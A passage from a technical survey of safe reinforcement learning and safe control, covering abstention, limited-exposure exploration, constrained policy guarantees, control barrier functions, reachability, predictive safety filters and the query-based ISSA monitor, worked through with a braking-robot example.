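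Being allowed to abstain helps an agent that already has a policy that works in familiar situations. In Liaw and Plaut's model, the agent sees an input x in each round and either commits to its policy or abstains. If it abstains, it receives a reward of 0 and doesn't learn what the policy would have earned. The reward for committing is at most 1 but has no lower limit. The policy earns a positive reward at x = 0, inputs farther from 0 are less familiar, and the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance.

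Their algorithm commits only within a trusted region around 0, and only where its data do not already show that committing does harm. If the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, its average regret per round tends to zero. The agent still makes mistakes inside the region, but the region limits their severity. The regret bound grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so it is most meaningful when there are few.

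Liaw and Plaut use another pair of worlds to prove that caution can't help if every input is unfamiliar. All inputs are at distance T, the number of rounds. Committing always earns 1 in one world and 1 − LT in the other. An agent that never commits loses T in the good world, while an agent that commits once in the bad world loses LT − 1. No strategy can therefore guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T. Abstaining also has to be safe, as it is for a parked robot but not for one that is 0.9 m from an obstacle and moving at 2 m/s. Other researchers let the agent ask a human mentor, but Liaw and Plaut doubt that every deployed system can have a supervisor.

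### Accepting a limited number of violations

If none of these assumptions holds, the agent can try to learn as much as possible from each mistake. In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) accept that a learner without a model will cause some damage during training, and try to limit how often it uses unsafe actions before it has found them all.

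In the simplest case, each action has its own unknown probability of causing damage and is safe only if that probability is zero. The agent tries actions at random and permanently discards any that causes damage. It never discards a safe action, and an unsafe action with damage probability μ lasts 1/μ tries on average. *Exposure* is the number of times the agent uses an unsafe action, whether or not damage follows. Suppose three of ten actions are unsafe, with damage probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01. The expected exposure is then at most 2 + 10 + 100 = 112, although damage occurs only three times. Most of this exposure comes from the unsafe action least likely to cause damage. If the agent picks uniformly among the remaining actions, the bound on the expected time to find all three is about 1,270 rounds. The agent can't tell when it has found every unsafe action unless it knows how small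 an unsafe action's damage probability can be.

Castellano and colleagues then allow actions to cause damage with a probability of up to μ. A single accident no longer proves that an action is unsafe, so the agent runs a statistical test on each action. After every try, the test compares how well damage rates of μ and μ − ε explain the results so far, and the agent discards the action once the evidence for the higher rate is strong enough. The designer chooses the gap ε and a tolerance α, the highest acceptable chance of discarding an action whose damage rate is at most μ − ε. Their bound gives the following figures for μ = 10%.

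| Damage rate of a clearly safe action | Chance of discarding a clearly safe action | Expected uses of each unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5% | At most 5% | At most 146 |
| Up to 5% | At most 1% | At most 224 |
| Up to 1% | At most 5% | At most 22 |
| Up to 1% | At most 1% | At most 33 |

A wider gap cuts exposure to unsafe actions more than sixfold, but the agent may then discard any number of acceptable actions with damage rates between 1% and 10%. To discard fewer of the clearly safe actions, the agent has to use the unsafe ones for longer.

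In problems with states, the agent also has to catch delayed damage. It marks an action as unsafe in a given state if the action causes damage directly or can lead to a state in which every action is already marked. For the braking robot, the marks would spread backwards from the 0.5 m line until they reached coasting at 1.1 m. The expected number of samples needed to find every unsafe pair of state and action is at most

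(L + 1) · (N/ρ) · log(N + 1),

where N is the number of pairs, ρ is the smallest non-zero transition probability, and L is the lag, the longest possible delay before the damage appears. With 100 states, 3 actions, ρ = 0.1 and a lag of 3, this is about 68,000 samples. Castellano and colleagues admit that the bound is loose. A more serious limitation is that the learner must be able to test any action in any state on request. A simulator allows this, but on a real robot someone would have to start it 0.9 m from the obstacle at 2 m/s.

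Wei and colleagues allow infinitely many states and noisy cost measurements, but assume the dynamics and rewards are linear in known features. In their setting, every state has a safe action, but the agent doesn't know which one. They count only the cost above the limit at each step, so safe steps can't make up for unsafe ones.

Their algorithm's total violation grows with the square root of the number of episodes, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. The average violation per episode therefore falls towards zero, but the guarantee sets no fixed limit on the total. A likely reason is that, because of the noise, an agent needs many tries to distinguish an action slightly above the limit from one slightly below it. Castellano and colleagues avoid this by not trying to classify actions inside the gap ε.

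Wei and colleagues encourage the agent to try risky-looking actions early, so that it can act safely in most later episodes. On a simulated 10 × 10 grid with hazards, their agent earned about as much reward as a learner that ignored the constraint, with much lower constraint cost. Their bound on regret grows at the same rate as that of the earlier method that knows a safe action for every state, so in this comparison the prior knowledge makes learning safer but not faster.

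### Guarantees for every policy the agent runs

Two papers from late 2026 prove that, with high probability, every policy an agent runs during learning meets its constraints. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents with several goals, such as working fast and using little energy. The dynamics and costs are unknown, but there are finitely many states and actions. In each episode, the agent computes a promising new policy and a pessimistic estimate of its cost. It then randomly runs either this policy or a known safe one, with probabilities that keep the expected cost within the limit. Li and colleagues prove three versions of the result, which differ in what the agent knows at the start.

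| Knowledge at the start | Violations during learning |
|---|---|
| A policy strictly within the limits, and its expected costs | None |
| Such a policy, but not its costs | None; the agent first runs the policy to estimate its costs |
| Only that such a policy exists | A bounded total during an estimation phase, then none |

"None" here refers to expected cost, averaged over everything random, including the choice between the two policies. In the first episode, the new policy picks actions uniformly at random. With the numbers from the slack example, the agent would have about a 16% chance of running this policy, and that would still count as zero violation. Li and colleagues also cover what they call stepwise safety, but that limits the expected cost at one fixed time step, averaged over the states the agent might be in, rather than the cost in every state. As in the slack example, the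 limit can't be zero.

The gap between the learned policy and the best safe one shrinks as 1/√T over T episodes, but the main term of the bound on this gap is inversely proportional to the square of the slack. Halving the slack can therefore multiply the number of episodes needed for the same guarantee by 16.

In the third version, the bound on total violation is the largest possible violation per episode times the length of the estimation phase. Li and colleagues call this bound constant because it doesn't grow with further training, but it can be very large. The training length they give as sufficient scales with H⁴S²A divided by the square of the slack, where H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. For 10 steps, 100 states, 3 actions and a slack of 1, this is 300 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

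*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) deals with agents that learn from people's judgments, as many language models do. Evaluators compare pairs of outputs for helpfulness and harmlessness, and also judge whether individual outputs are acceptable. A *zeroth-order* method improves a policy by running slightly altered copies of it and comparing the results. These copies could be unsafe, so the safety guarantee has to cover them too.

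The method maximises

helpfulness + η · Σ log(margin),

where each margin is the amount by which the policy exceeds a required level of harmlessness, and η is a small positive number. The logarithm falls without limit as a margin approaches zero, which pushes the policy away from the boundary. The agent uses pessimistic estimates of the margins and makes each update small enough that no margin loses more than half its value. A margin of 0.4, for example, stays at or above 0.2 after one update.

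The guarantee requires a known starting policy that meets every constraint with some margin. It also assumes that small changes to the policy have bounded effects and that the relation between an output's quality and people's answers is known. Finally, it assumes that whenever the policy is close to violating constraints, some change to it would increase every margin that has become small. Chen and colleagues, like Li and colleagues, constrain only an expected total, so occasional harmful outputs are still possible.

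Learning this way takes a lot of data. To get within ε of the best policy, up to logarithmic factors, the method needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ trajectories and 1/ε⁸ human judgments, plus terms that grow with the number of trainable parameters. Halving ε multiplies these leading terms by 64 and 256.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on a language model with 3 billion parameters, training only an add-on with 8 parameters. They used simulated evaluators instead of people. None of the policies the method ran had a negative estimated margin, compared with 43.5% of the main policies from a Lagrangian-style method. The safer method raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74, while the Lagrangian-style method reached 2.94.

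## How does safe control prevent violations, and what must it know?

The agents in the previous section started with a known safe action, a safe policy or a bound on how quickly things can change. In safe control, an engineer instead starts with the equations of motion and uses them to build a monitor.

*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of such monitors, argues that every provably correct one relies on a *fallback*, a policy that can keep the system safe from its current state. For the braking robot, the fallback is to brake fully. The monitor accepts a proposed action only if the fallback would still work afterwards. If the fallback works in the starting state, the system never violates its constraint, whatever the learning policy proposes. Monitors differ mainly in how they check that the fallback would still work, and the check determines how much knowledge of the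 dynamics they require.

### Forward invariance and barrier functions

A set of states is *forward invariant* if a system that starts inside it never leaves. The user's safe set usually lacks this property, because it contains irrecoverable states such as 0.9 m at 2 m/s. Engineers therefore look for a smaller, forward invariant set inside it and describe that set with a function h of the state, which is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside.

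Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the basic test to work by Nagumo in the 1940s. For a smooth h, the set is forward invariant exactly when h never decreases on the edge, or ḣ ≥ 0 wherever h = 0, where ḣ is the rate at which h changes. This test puts no limit on how fast the system may approach the edge. Barrier functions extend it to the inside of the set by requiring

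ḣ ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive number, the decay rate. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. Close to the edge it may fall only slowly, and on the edge it may not fall at all. Even if h always falls as fast as the condition permits, it shrinks exponentially and never reaches zero.

The function h is a *control barrier function* if, in every state of the set, at least one available action satisfies this condition. Ames and colleagues state the main theorem, which is that any sufficiently smooth controller that always picks such an action keeps the system in the set. They also give a converse for closed, bounded sets. If some controller can keep the system in the set, h satisfies a slightly more general condition, in which an increasing function of h replaces αh.

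For the braking robot, a suitable function is

h = d − 0.5 − v²/8,

where d is the distance to the obstacle and v the speed. It gives the margin that would remain after a full stop. The distance shrinks at rate v, and braking with strength b reduces the speed at rate b, so

ḣ = −v + (v/4)b.

At 1.2 m and 2 m/s, h is 1.2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.2 and ḣ is −2 + 0.5b. With a decay rate of 1, the condition is −2 + 0.5b ≥ −0.2, which gives b ≥ 3.6 m/s². If the learning policy's action is to coast, the monitor replaces it with braking at 3.6 m/s², but it leaves an action of braking at 4 m/s² unchanged.

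Several facts about the robot and its surroundings went into this short calculation:

- The obstacle stands still. If it were a person walking towards the robot at 0.5 m/s, ḣ would be −2.5 + 0.5b and the condition would require 4.6 m/s², more than the brakes can deliver.
- The brakes produce the commanded deceleration immediately.
- Their maximum is 4 m/s², which is where the 8 in h comes from. On the wet floor that halves the braking strength, the robot at 1.2 m is already in an irrecoverable state, although the monitor still calculates a margin of 0.2 m.
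- The sensors measure distance and speed correctly.

The decay rate, by contrast, is a choice. At 2 m/s, a rate of 1 makes the robot start braking 3 m from the obstacle, while a rate of 10 lets it keep its speed until 1.2 m. With a higher rate, the monitor interferes less but has less time to react. With a rate of 20, the robot may still be keeping its speed at 1.1 m, and if the monitor acts only every tenth of a second, the robot reaches 0.9 m before the next correction. For a controller that acts in steps, Hsu and colleagues require the decay rate α to be less than one divided by the length of a step, which here is 10. Their proof also ignores small errors that build up within a step.

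### Finding the nearest safe action

Most machines have more than one command, so many different corrections could make an action safe. The choice is easy if the dynamics are *control-affine*, meaning linear in the action:

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u.

Here x is the state, u the action, f(x) the motion that would happen with u = 0, and g(x) the effect of each command. The barrier condition then becomes

∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u ≥ −αh(x),

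where ∇h, the gradient, gives the change in h for a small change in each state variable. In a given state, everything in this inequality except u is a known number. The safe actions therefore form a *half-space*: with two commands, a straight line divides the safe actions from the unsafe ones. The monitor picks the safe action closest to the nominal action by solving

minimise ½‖u − u_nominal‖² subject to the inequality above.

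This is a *quadratic program*, a type of problem that standard software can solve quickly enough to repeat at every control step. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed the approach with cars in mind and added a performance condition to the safety condition. When the two conflict, as when cruise control should hold its speed but the car ahead is too close, the program can relax only the performance condition.

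For example, a small robot that sets its own velocity directly might be 0.7 m from an obstacle. With h = d − 0.5, h is 0.2, and a decay rate of 1 limits the robot's approach speed to 0.2 m/s. If the policy proposes 1 m/s towards the obstacle and 1 m/s to the left, the monitor cuts the speed towards the obstacle to 0.2 m/s and leaves the leftward speed unchanged, so the robot moves around the obstacle.

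If the robot's goal is directly behind the obstacle, however, the policy may propose no sideways motion. The robot then slows down and stops in front of the obstacle, safe but unable to reach its goal. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses such unwanted resting points, as well as endless loops and unbounded trajectories, in systems whose original controller would always have reached its target.

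The engineer needs f and g as formulas to write down the half-space. Zhao and colleagues point out that with black-box dynamics it is hard even to describe the set of safe actions, let alone find the nearest one.

### Why limited actions make barrier functions hard to find

Running the monitor is easy once h is known, but finding h is harder. The obvious choice for the braking robot, h = d − 0.5, does not work because its rate of change is −v, which no braking command can change instantly.

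Ames and colleagues describe a remedy, the exponential barrier function, which differentiates h again until the action appears. With two decay rates p₁ and p₂, the condition for the robot becomes

b ≥ (p₁ + p₂)v − p₁p₂(d − 0.5).

In one simulation, a two-legged robot uses two such conditions to walk across stepping stones. One keeps the swinging foot inside a large circle and the other keeps it outside a smaller one, so the foot lands on the stone when both are met.

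The theory is simplest if actions have no limits, but braking is limited. If p₁ and p₂ are both 2, the condition keeps the robot at least 1.5 m from the obstacle at 2 m/s. At that distance, the robot must brake at 4 m/s² to keep satisfying the condition, which is the most its brakes can deliver. At 3 m/s the minimum distance is 2 m, and the robot must brake at 6 m/s² there. The quadratic program then has no solution, even though the robot could still stop in time by braking at 4 m/s². Lowering both rates to 1 fixes this for speeds up to 4 m/s, but increases the minimum distance at 2 m/s to 2.5 m, when 1 m would be enough.

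Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study this failure in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*. For linear dynamics and linear safety functions, they calculate the region where the program has a solution and identify conflicts that no choice of decay rate can remove. Their examples include an aircraft and the double integrator, where the action sets the acceleration, as it does for the braking robot.

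Limits on actions also weaken a barrier function's ability to bring a system back after noise pushes it slightly out of the set. Outside the set, h is negative and the condition requires it to rise, but the braking robot can't raise it. Full braking gives ḣ = −v + v = 0, which only stops h from falling.

Constructing h from the fallback is more reliable. Ames and colleagues define h(x) as the smallest safety margin the system would reach by carrying out the fallback from state x. For full braking, this gives exactly d − 0.5 − v²/8. Under mild conditions the result is a valid barrier function, because the fallback always satisfies the condition. But the fallback limits the size of the safe set. If it brakes at only 2 m/s², the set's boundary at a speed of 2 m/s moves from d = 1 m to d = 1.5 m.

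For many machines, there is no formula for this smallest margin. A computer can simulate the fallback instead, but the quadratic program also needs the gradient of h, and estimating it takes much more computation as the number of state variables grows. When the equations of motion are polynomials, an optimisation method called sum-of-squares programming can search for a polynomial h, usually by fixing some of the unknowns, solving for the rest and then swapping. Hsu and colleagues conclude that existing methods for constructing barrier functions tend to work only for restricted classes of systems and scale poorly to complicated robots, especially among other moving agents.

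### The safe set algorithm

Liu and Tomizuka introduced the safe set algorithm in 2014. Like the safe set actor-critic, it relies on a safety index φ, which plays the role of −h. While φ is negative, the algorithm leaves every action alone. When φ is zero or positive, the action must reduce it at no less than a fixed rate η:

φ̇ ≤ −η whenever φ ≥ 0.

With control-affine dynamics, this condition also defines a half-space of actions, and a quadratic program finds the nearest safe one. The designer builds the index φ from the user's constraint, a function φ₀ that must stay at or below zero, by adding multiples of its rates of change until the action immediately affects φ. Zhao and colleagues restate the original guarantee that, if actions have no limits, some action always satisfies the condition, and the states where both φ and φ₀ are at or below zero form a forward-invariant set.

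The actor-critic's index shows what happens with real brakes. For the braking robot, it is

φ = 0.25 − d² + kv, and so φ̇ = 2dv − kb.

With k = 0.5, φ is slightly positive at 1.1 m and 2 m/s, and the robot would have to brake at 8.8 m/s² just to stop φ from rising, so the safe control set is empty. To avoid this at speeds up to 2 m/s, k must be at least about 2.1. With k = 2.25 and η = 0.25, the monitor does not intervene at 2.3 m, where φ is −0.54. If the robot coasts for one step to 2.1 m, φ rises to 0.34 and the monitor requires braking of at least 3.84 m/s². Zhao and colleagues later developed a rule that sets such parameters from bounds on the robot's motion.

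The calculation at each step remains small even for machines with many state variables, because it uses only the values of φ, f and g in the current state. Most of the difficulty is in designing φ, as with barrier functions.

Wei and Liu (2019), in *Safe Control Algorithms Using Energy Functions*, compared several methods on four simulated robots that had to reach a series of goals near a moving person. A model learned from three volunteers controlled the person's movements. The table gives the average number of goals each method reached at its most efficient collision-free setting, over 40 scenarios of 30 seconds each.

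| Method | Ball | Wheeled robot | Factory arm | Four-joint arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | 6.07 | 2.73 | 0.37 | 2.53 |
| Safe set algorithm | 5.17 | 2.37 | Collided | 4.53 |
| Sliding mode | 5.37 | 3.23 | 0.39 | 5.83 |
| Sublevel safe set | 7.23 | 3.13 | 0.96 | 5.23 |

The safe set algorithm intervenes less often than the barrier method but more sharply. After seeing this, Wei and Liu designed the sublevel version, which intervenes only when φ is at or above zero and requires a reduction proportional to φ. The older sliding-mode method, which applies a push of fixed strength when φ reaches zero, did best on two robots, to the researchers' surprise. The safe set algorithm's collisions on the factory arm show how much its proof depends on an accurate model of everything that moves. They don't contradict the proof, because the tests included noise and a person whose movements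 the robot had to estimate.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Instead of guessing a function and checking it, *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* calculates the best one. Engineers treat safety as a game between the controller and an opponent who controls every disturbance, such as wind or modelling errors, within stated bounds. The value V(x) is the smallest safety margin that will ever occur from state x if both sides play as well as possible. A computer finds it by working backwards in time:

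V_k(x) = min{ g(x), max_u min_w V_{k+1}(f(x, u, w)) }.

Here g(x) is the current margin, which is d − 0.5 in this example, w is the disturbance, and f(x, u, w) is the next state. The value is the smaller of the current margin and the best value the controller can guarantee at the next step. For the braking robot with no disturbance and 0.1-second steps, the calculation gives the following margins in metres.

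| Steps ahead | From 1.1 m at 2 m/s | From 0.9 m at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| 5 or more | 0.10 | −0.10 |

Both columns look safe at first and differ only after three steps. The final values equal d − 0.5 − v²/8, so for this robot V is the earlier barrier function. If the brakes might deliver anything between 3 and 4 m/s², the opponent always chooses 3, so the robot must start braking by 1.17 m, as with the calibrated model.

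The states with V ≥ 0 form the *maximal safe set*, which contains every state from which the system can stay safe. A monitor based on this set accepts any action that keeps the system inside it under the worst disturbance, and replaces any other action with the one that has the highest value. Apart from numerical error, this guarantees safety against every disturbance within the bounds while blocking as few actions as possible. Hsu and colleagues describe a quadrotor drone that learned to hover in wind using this kind of fallback.

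The engineer must supply the dynamics, the limits on actions and the bounds on disturbances for the whole region of interest. The computer normally stores V on a grid. With 100 values per state variable, the braking robot's two variables need 10,000 grid points, but six variables need a trillion. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous variables, and a drone model with position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate has twelve.

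Neural networks can approximate V for larger systems, and some training methods need only a simulator, but a network by itself comes with no guarantee, a problem that remains open in 2026. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) argues that such learned monitors need a lot of data because their training data do not target the edge of the safe set. It instead generates trajectories that only just satisfy the constraints, trains a monitor on them, and uses it to assist human drivers at the limits of a vehicle's grip.

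The basic reachability monitor also causes jerky motion when a policy keeps pushing towards the edge of the safe set, because the monitor does nothing until the last moment and then takes over completely. If V is smooth, engineers can use it as a barrier function and let the quadratic program make gentler corrections.

### Predictive safety filters

A monitor doesn't need V for every state if it can find one safe sequence of actions from the current state. *Model predictive shielding* simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback. It accepts the action if the simulation has no violations and reaches a set of states in which the system can stay safe indefinitely, such as standing still.

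If the proposed action is to coast when the braking robot is at 1.2 m and moving at 2 m/s, the simulation puts it at 1.0 m after one step and then stops it exactly on the 0.5 m line, so the monitor accepts. If the proposed action is to coast from 1.1 m, the simulated robot crosses the line, so the monitor brakes instead. Braking is known to work from 1.1 m because the monitor checked this before accepting the previous action. Each successful check therefore also establishes that braking will work at the next step.

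A *predictive safety filter* searches for a suitable escape plan instead of relying on a fixed fallback. At every step it solves

minimise ‖u₀ − u_nominal‖²

subject to: each predicted state is safe, and the last one lies in the terminal safe set.

The system takes only the first action, u₀, and the filter then plans again from the new state. If the filter can't find a new plan, it continues with the old one. To handle disturbances, many versions surround the plan with a *tube* that contains every possible deviation and require the whole tube to be safe. Under the assumed bounds, this guarantees safety at all future times. Hsu and colleagues report that the first tube-based filters covered linear dynamics, and that extensions to nonlinear dynamics use sampling or statistical bounds.

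Such a filter does not use the grid, so the computation it needs does not grow exponentially with the number of state variables in the same way. But it has to solve an optimisation problem within each control step, which can be slow for large systems with complicated constraints. It also needs a dynamics model, bounds on the disturbances and a known terminal safe set.

Safe control does not always require a map of the environment. Hsu and colleagues describe a robot in an unmapped building that rejects any action after which it could no longer stop within the space its sensors have already found to be free. The robot does have to know how well it can brake, and the proof assumes that nothing else in the building moves.

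In *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters*, Milios, Wabersich and colleagues (2024) note that many tasks require a system to settle down as well as satisfy constraints. They add conditions that guarantee the system settles down, and test them on a driver-assistance task in which a car follows a reference path. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares how restrictive three monitors built around a fallback are, using a direct measure: the situations in which each leaves the proposed action alone.

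### What caution costs in reward

Hsu and colleagues show that if a monitor blocks only the actions that leave the maximal safe set, the best policy using it performs as well as the best policy that is safe without a monitor. Any worse performance comes from blocking actions that were safe.

This loss can be large even when the model is exactly right. Suppose the braking robot drives through a warehouse where it can see only 1.5 m ahead and must assume that an obstacle stands just beyond that. Its reward is the distance it covers, and its monitor acts every tenth of a second. Each monitor would permit at most the following steady speed.

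| Monitor | Highest steady speed |
|---|---|
| Reachability | 2.5 m/s |
| Barrier h = d − 0.5 − v²/8, decay rate 5 | 2.1 m/s |
| Predictive filter that plans only 0.4 s ahead | 1.2 m/s |
| Exponential barrier, both rates 2 | 1.0 m/s |
| Barrier h = d − 0.5 − v²/8, decay rate 1 | 0.9 m/s |
| Safety index with k = 2.25 | 0.9 m/s |

All six monitors use the same facts about the robot and prevent violations, yet the slowest robots earn little more than a third of the reward of the fastest. The predictive filter loses speed because its short horizon leaves only three steps to brake after the proposed action. That is enough to stop from 1.2 m/s, so the filter would reject higher speeds even in an empty hall. With a horizon of one second, it would match reachability. The barrier with a decay rate of 1 loses just as much as the poorly shaped safety index, but the designer can recover most of that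 loss by changing only the decay rate.

*Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (Garg, Usevitch and colleagues, 2023) presents ways to tune such parameters while the system is running. The tutorial also addresses a limitation of the quadratic program, which finds the smallest correction for the current moment without considering later ones. A robot that corrects its path only slightly now may have to brake hard a second later, even though turning earlier would have kept it moving.

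Worst-case assumptions about other people can reduce performance even more than a badly tuned monitor. If a robot assumes that everyone nearby might step into its path, it may find no safe way forward and stop, which researchers call the freezing robot problem. Hsu and colleagues recall early self-driving prototypes that could not find a provably safe merge on a moderately busy motorway and took the exit instead.

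## How can a monitor work by only querying the dynamics?

The quadratic programs in the previous section need the equations of motion. A monitor with only a simulator has no formula for the set of safe actions, so it must test actions one at a time.

*Model-free Safe Control for Zero-Violation Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and Liu, 2021) showed that querying the dynamics can be enough for a mobile robot that has to avoid obstacles on a flat floor. In its *implicit safe set algorithm* (ISSA), the designer first chooses, offline, a safety index φ for which a safe action exists in every state. While the robot moves, the monitor tests actions by querying the simulator until it finds a safe one close to the nominal action. In the experiments, each query runs the training simulator forward one step, reads the result and restores the earlier state.

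### Choosing the index from a top speed and a braking limit

ISSA uses the same formula for φ as the safe set actor-critic:

φ = σ + d_minⁿ − dⁿ − k·ḋ,

where d is again the distance to an obstacle and d_min the smallest allowed distance. With several obstacles, φ is the largest of their individual values. The designer picks σ, n and k so that

n(σ + d_minⁿ + k·v_max)^((n−1)/n) / k ≤ −a_min / v_max.

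Here v_max is the highest speed relative to an obstacle, and a_min is the most negative acceleration, so −a_min is the braking strength. The rule uses no other information about the dynamics.

With n = 1 the exponent is zero, and the rule shrinks to k ≥ v_max/(−a_min). If the braking robot's top speed is 2 m/s, k must be at least 2/4 = 0.5. The index is then

φ = σ + 0.5 − d + 0.5v,

which at 2 m/s reaches zero at a distance of 1.5 m plus σ. In this version σ only has to be positive, so the next few examples ignore it.

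Braking with strength b changes φ at a rate of v − kb. Under full braking with k = 0.5, this rate is v − 2, which is never positive at speeds up to 2 m/s. With k = 0.4, it is v − 1.6, so at top speed φ would rise even under full braking and no action would be safe.

Someone who knew the brakes exactly could let the robot come within 1.0 m before braking. The index adds half a metre because a robot that keeps φ at zero brakes less hard as it slows down, at 4 m/s² when its speed is 2 m/s but only 2 m/s² when its speed is 1 m/s. It therefore needs twice the distance it would need if it braked fully until it stopped. The table shows the distance at which each limit lies, using the smallest k that the rule permits.

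| Speed | Exact stopping limit | Index with n = 1, k = 0.5 | Index with n = 2, k = 2.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.53 m | 0.75 m | 1.14 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.63 m | 1.00 m | 1.54 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.00 m | 1.50 m | 2.12 m |

Changing n from 1 to 2 makes the index stricter at every speed in the table, because the brakes are too weak for n = 2 with k = 0.5 and the rule requires the designer to raise k. Zhao and colleagues describe a larger n as strict close to an obstacle and permissive far from it, which is true if k stays the same. With k fixed at 0.5, for example, the same change in n would move the limit at 2 m/s from 1.5 m to 1.12 m.

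A higher top speed also makes the rule stricter even when the robot drives slowly. If the robot could reach 4 m/s, k would have to be at least 1, and the limit at 2 m/s would move out to 2.5 m. Halving the braking strength would have the same effect.

To see what k does, Zhao and colleagues picked a random state with a positive index and mapped which combinations of driving and turning commands would reduce the index. No combination reduced an index based on distance alone. Adding a speed term made some combinations safe, and the safe region grew as they raised k from 0.25 to 5. But a larger k also lowered the robot's reward, so they recommend the smallest k that leaves a safe action in every state.

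*Winning a Won Game*, a 2026 paper on black-box systems, replaces the hand-designed index with value functions that rate each state and action. It proves that its monitor can always continue safely from a set of states that these functions define, even under the worst permitted disturbance. The monitor needs neither equations nor gradients. But the proof assumes that someone has already obtained the value functions, whereas the designer of ISSA's index needs only a formula and two limits.

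### One query per action

While the robot moves, ISSA counts an action u in state x as safe if

φ(f(x, u)) ≤ max(φ(x) − η, 0),

where f(x, u) is the next state that the simulator returns. If φ is at or below zero, it must stay there. If φ is positive, it must fall by at least η or reach zero. The design rule above sets η to zero, so a positive φ only has to stop rising.

With the index, one query is enough to detect that coasting from 1.1 m at 2 m/s is a mistake, even though the next state is still in the user's safe set. The index would rise from 0.4 to 0.6, so ISSA rejects the action. Model predictive shielding would also reject it, but would simulate the whole stop first. ISSA needs to check only one step because the design rule already ensures that a safe action will exist in the next state too.

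Suppose the robot is 1.6 m from the obstacle at 2 m/s, the monitor acts every tenth of a second, and the policy proposes to coast. The index is −0.1 now. It would rise to 0.1 after coasting and fall to −0.12 after full braking. The gentlest safe action is to brake at about 1.82 m/s². ISSA doesn't have the equations to solve for this value, so it has to find it by trial.

If the policy keeps proposing to coast, the monitor brakes at about 3.3, 2.7 and 2.2 m/s² in the next three steps. The robot loses 18% of its speed in each step and approaches the 0.5 m line without crossing it.

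### Searching for the nearest safe action

When the nominal action is unsafe, the nearest safe action lies on the boundary of the safe control set. From any action inside the set, the monitor could still move a little closer to the nominal one. ISSA therefore searches only for boundary points, with a procedure called AdamBA, short for adaptive momentum boundary approximation:

1. Starting from the nominal action, draw several random directions in the space of actions.
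2. Test an action a short step away in each direction. While the result is unsafe, double the step and test again. Drop the direction if the search leaves the allowed range.
3. When a test succeeds, the boundary lies between that action and the last unsafe one. Keep halving this interval until it is shorter than a tolerance ε, and return its safe end.
4. From all the actions found, use the one closest to the nominal action.

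For the braking robot, the monitor has only two directions to search, braking and accelerating. Suppose the robot can do both at up to 4 m/s², the first step is 0.5 and ε is 0.1. On the accelerating side, 0.5, 1.5 and 3.5 all fail, and the next step is out of range. On the braking side, 0.5 and 1.5 fail but 3.5 succeeds. The monitor then repeatedly halves the interval between 1.5 and 3.5, testing 2.5, 2, 1.75, 1.875 and 1.8125, and ends with braking at 1.875 m/s². The search takes 12 queries, including the check of the nominal action.

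With both a driving and a turning command, the directions spread over a plane and the monitor can miss the best one. If it samples ten directions uniformly at random, the closest is about 16° off on average. When the boundary is a straight line, an error of that size makes the correction 4% larger than necessary. With three directions, the average error is 45°, which makes the correction 41% larger. A poor choice of direction can reduce reward, but it doesn't affect safety, because the search returns only actions that the simulator has checked.

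Zhao and colleagues recommend a first step of 5 to 10% of the scale of the space, and a tolerance that matches the precision of the robot's actuators. The monitor wastes queries on doubling if the first step is very small. A very large step overshoots and requires more halving.

### When the search finds nothing

The search can fail even when safe actions exist. If the boundary is a straight line, half of all directions point away from it, so three random directions all miss it one time in eight. Doubling the step can also jump over a narrow range of safe actions. For example, at 1.5 m and 2 m/s, the braking robot must brake at 3.64 to 4 m/s². The search tests 0.5, 1.5 and 3.5, then steps past 4 to 7.5 without having found a safe action.

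ISSA then lays a grid over the whole range of actions and refines it until one grid point is safe. For the braking robot, the coarse grid of −4, 0 and 4 already contains a safe action, full braking. Zhao and colleagues call this safe point the *anchor*. It may be far from the nominal action, so ISSA looks for a boundary point on the line between the two.

The first attempt starts at the nominal action with a step of a quarter of the distance to the anchor. The step doubles each time, so the search tests points one quarter and three quarters of the way, then goes past the anchor. In the example these points are braking at 1 and 3 m/s², and both are unsafe. ISSA then searches backwards from the anchor, again with a step of one quarter. Its first test is at 3 m/s², which the first attempt already found unsafe, so the boundary lies between 3 and 4 m/s², and repeatedly halving that interval finds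 it. The backward search can't fail, because it starts from a safe point and runs only when the three-quarter point is unsafe.

The grid search finds an anchor if the safe control set contains a small cube. If the cube's sides have length s, every grid with a spacing below s has a point inside it. ISSA keeps refining the grid, so it reaches such a spacing after finitely many queries.

The proof infers that such a cube exists from the safe control set being nonempty, but a nonempty set can have zero width. For example, as the time step approaches zero, a braking robot with k = 0.5, a speed of 2 m/s and φ = 0 has only one safe action, full braking. A grid finds that action only if one of its points is the maximum braking value. With k = 0.6, any braking from 3.33 to 4 m/s² is safe. A designer should therefore choose a k slightly above the minimum, despite the small loss of reward.

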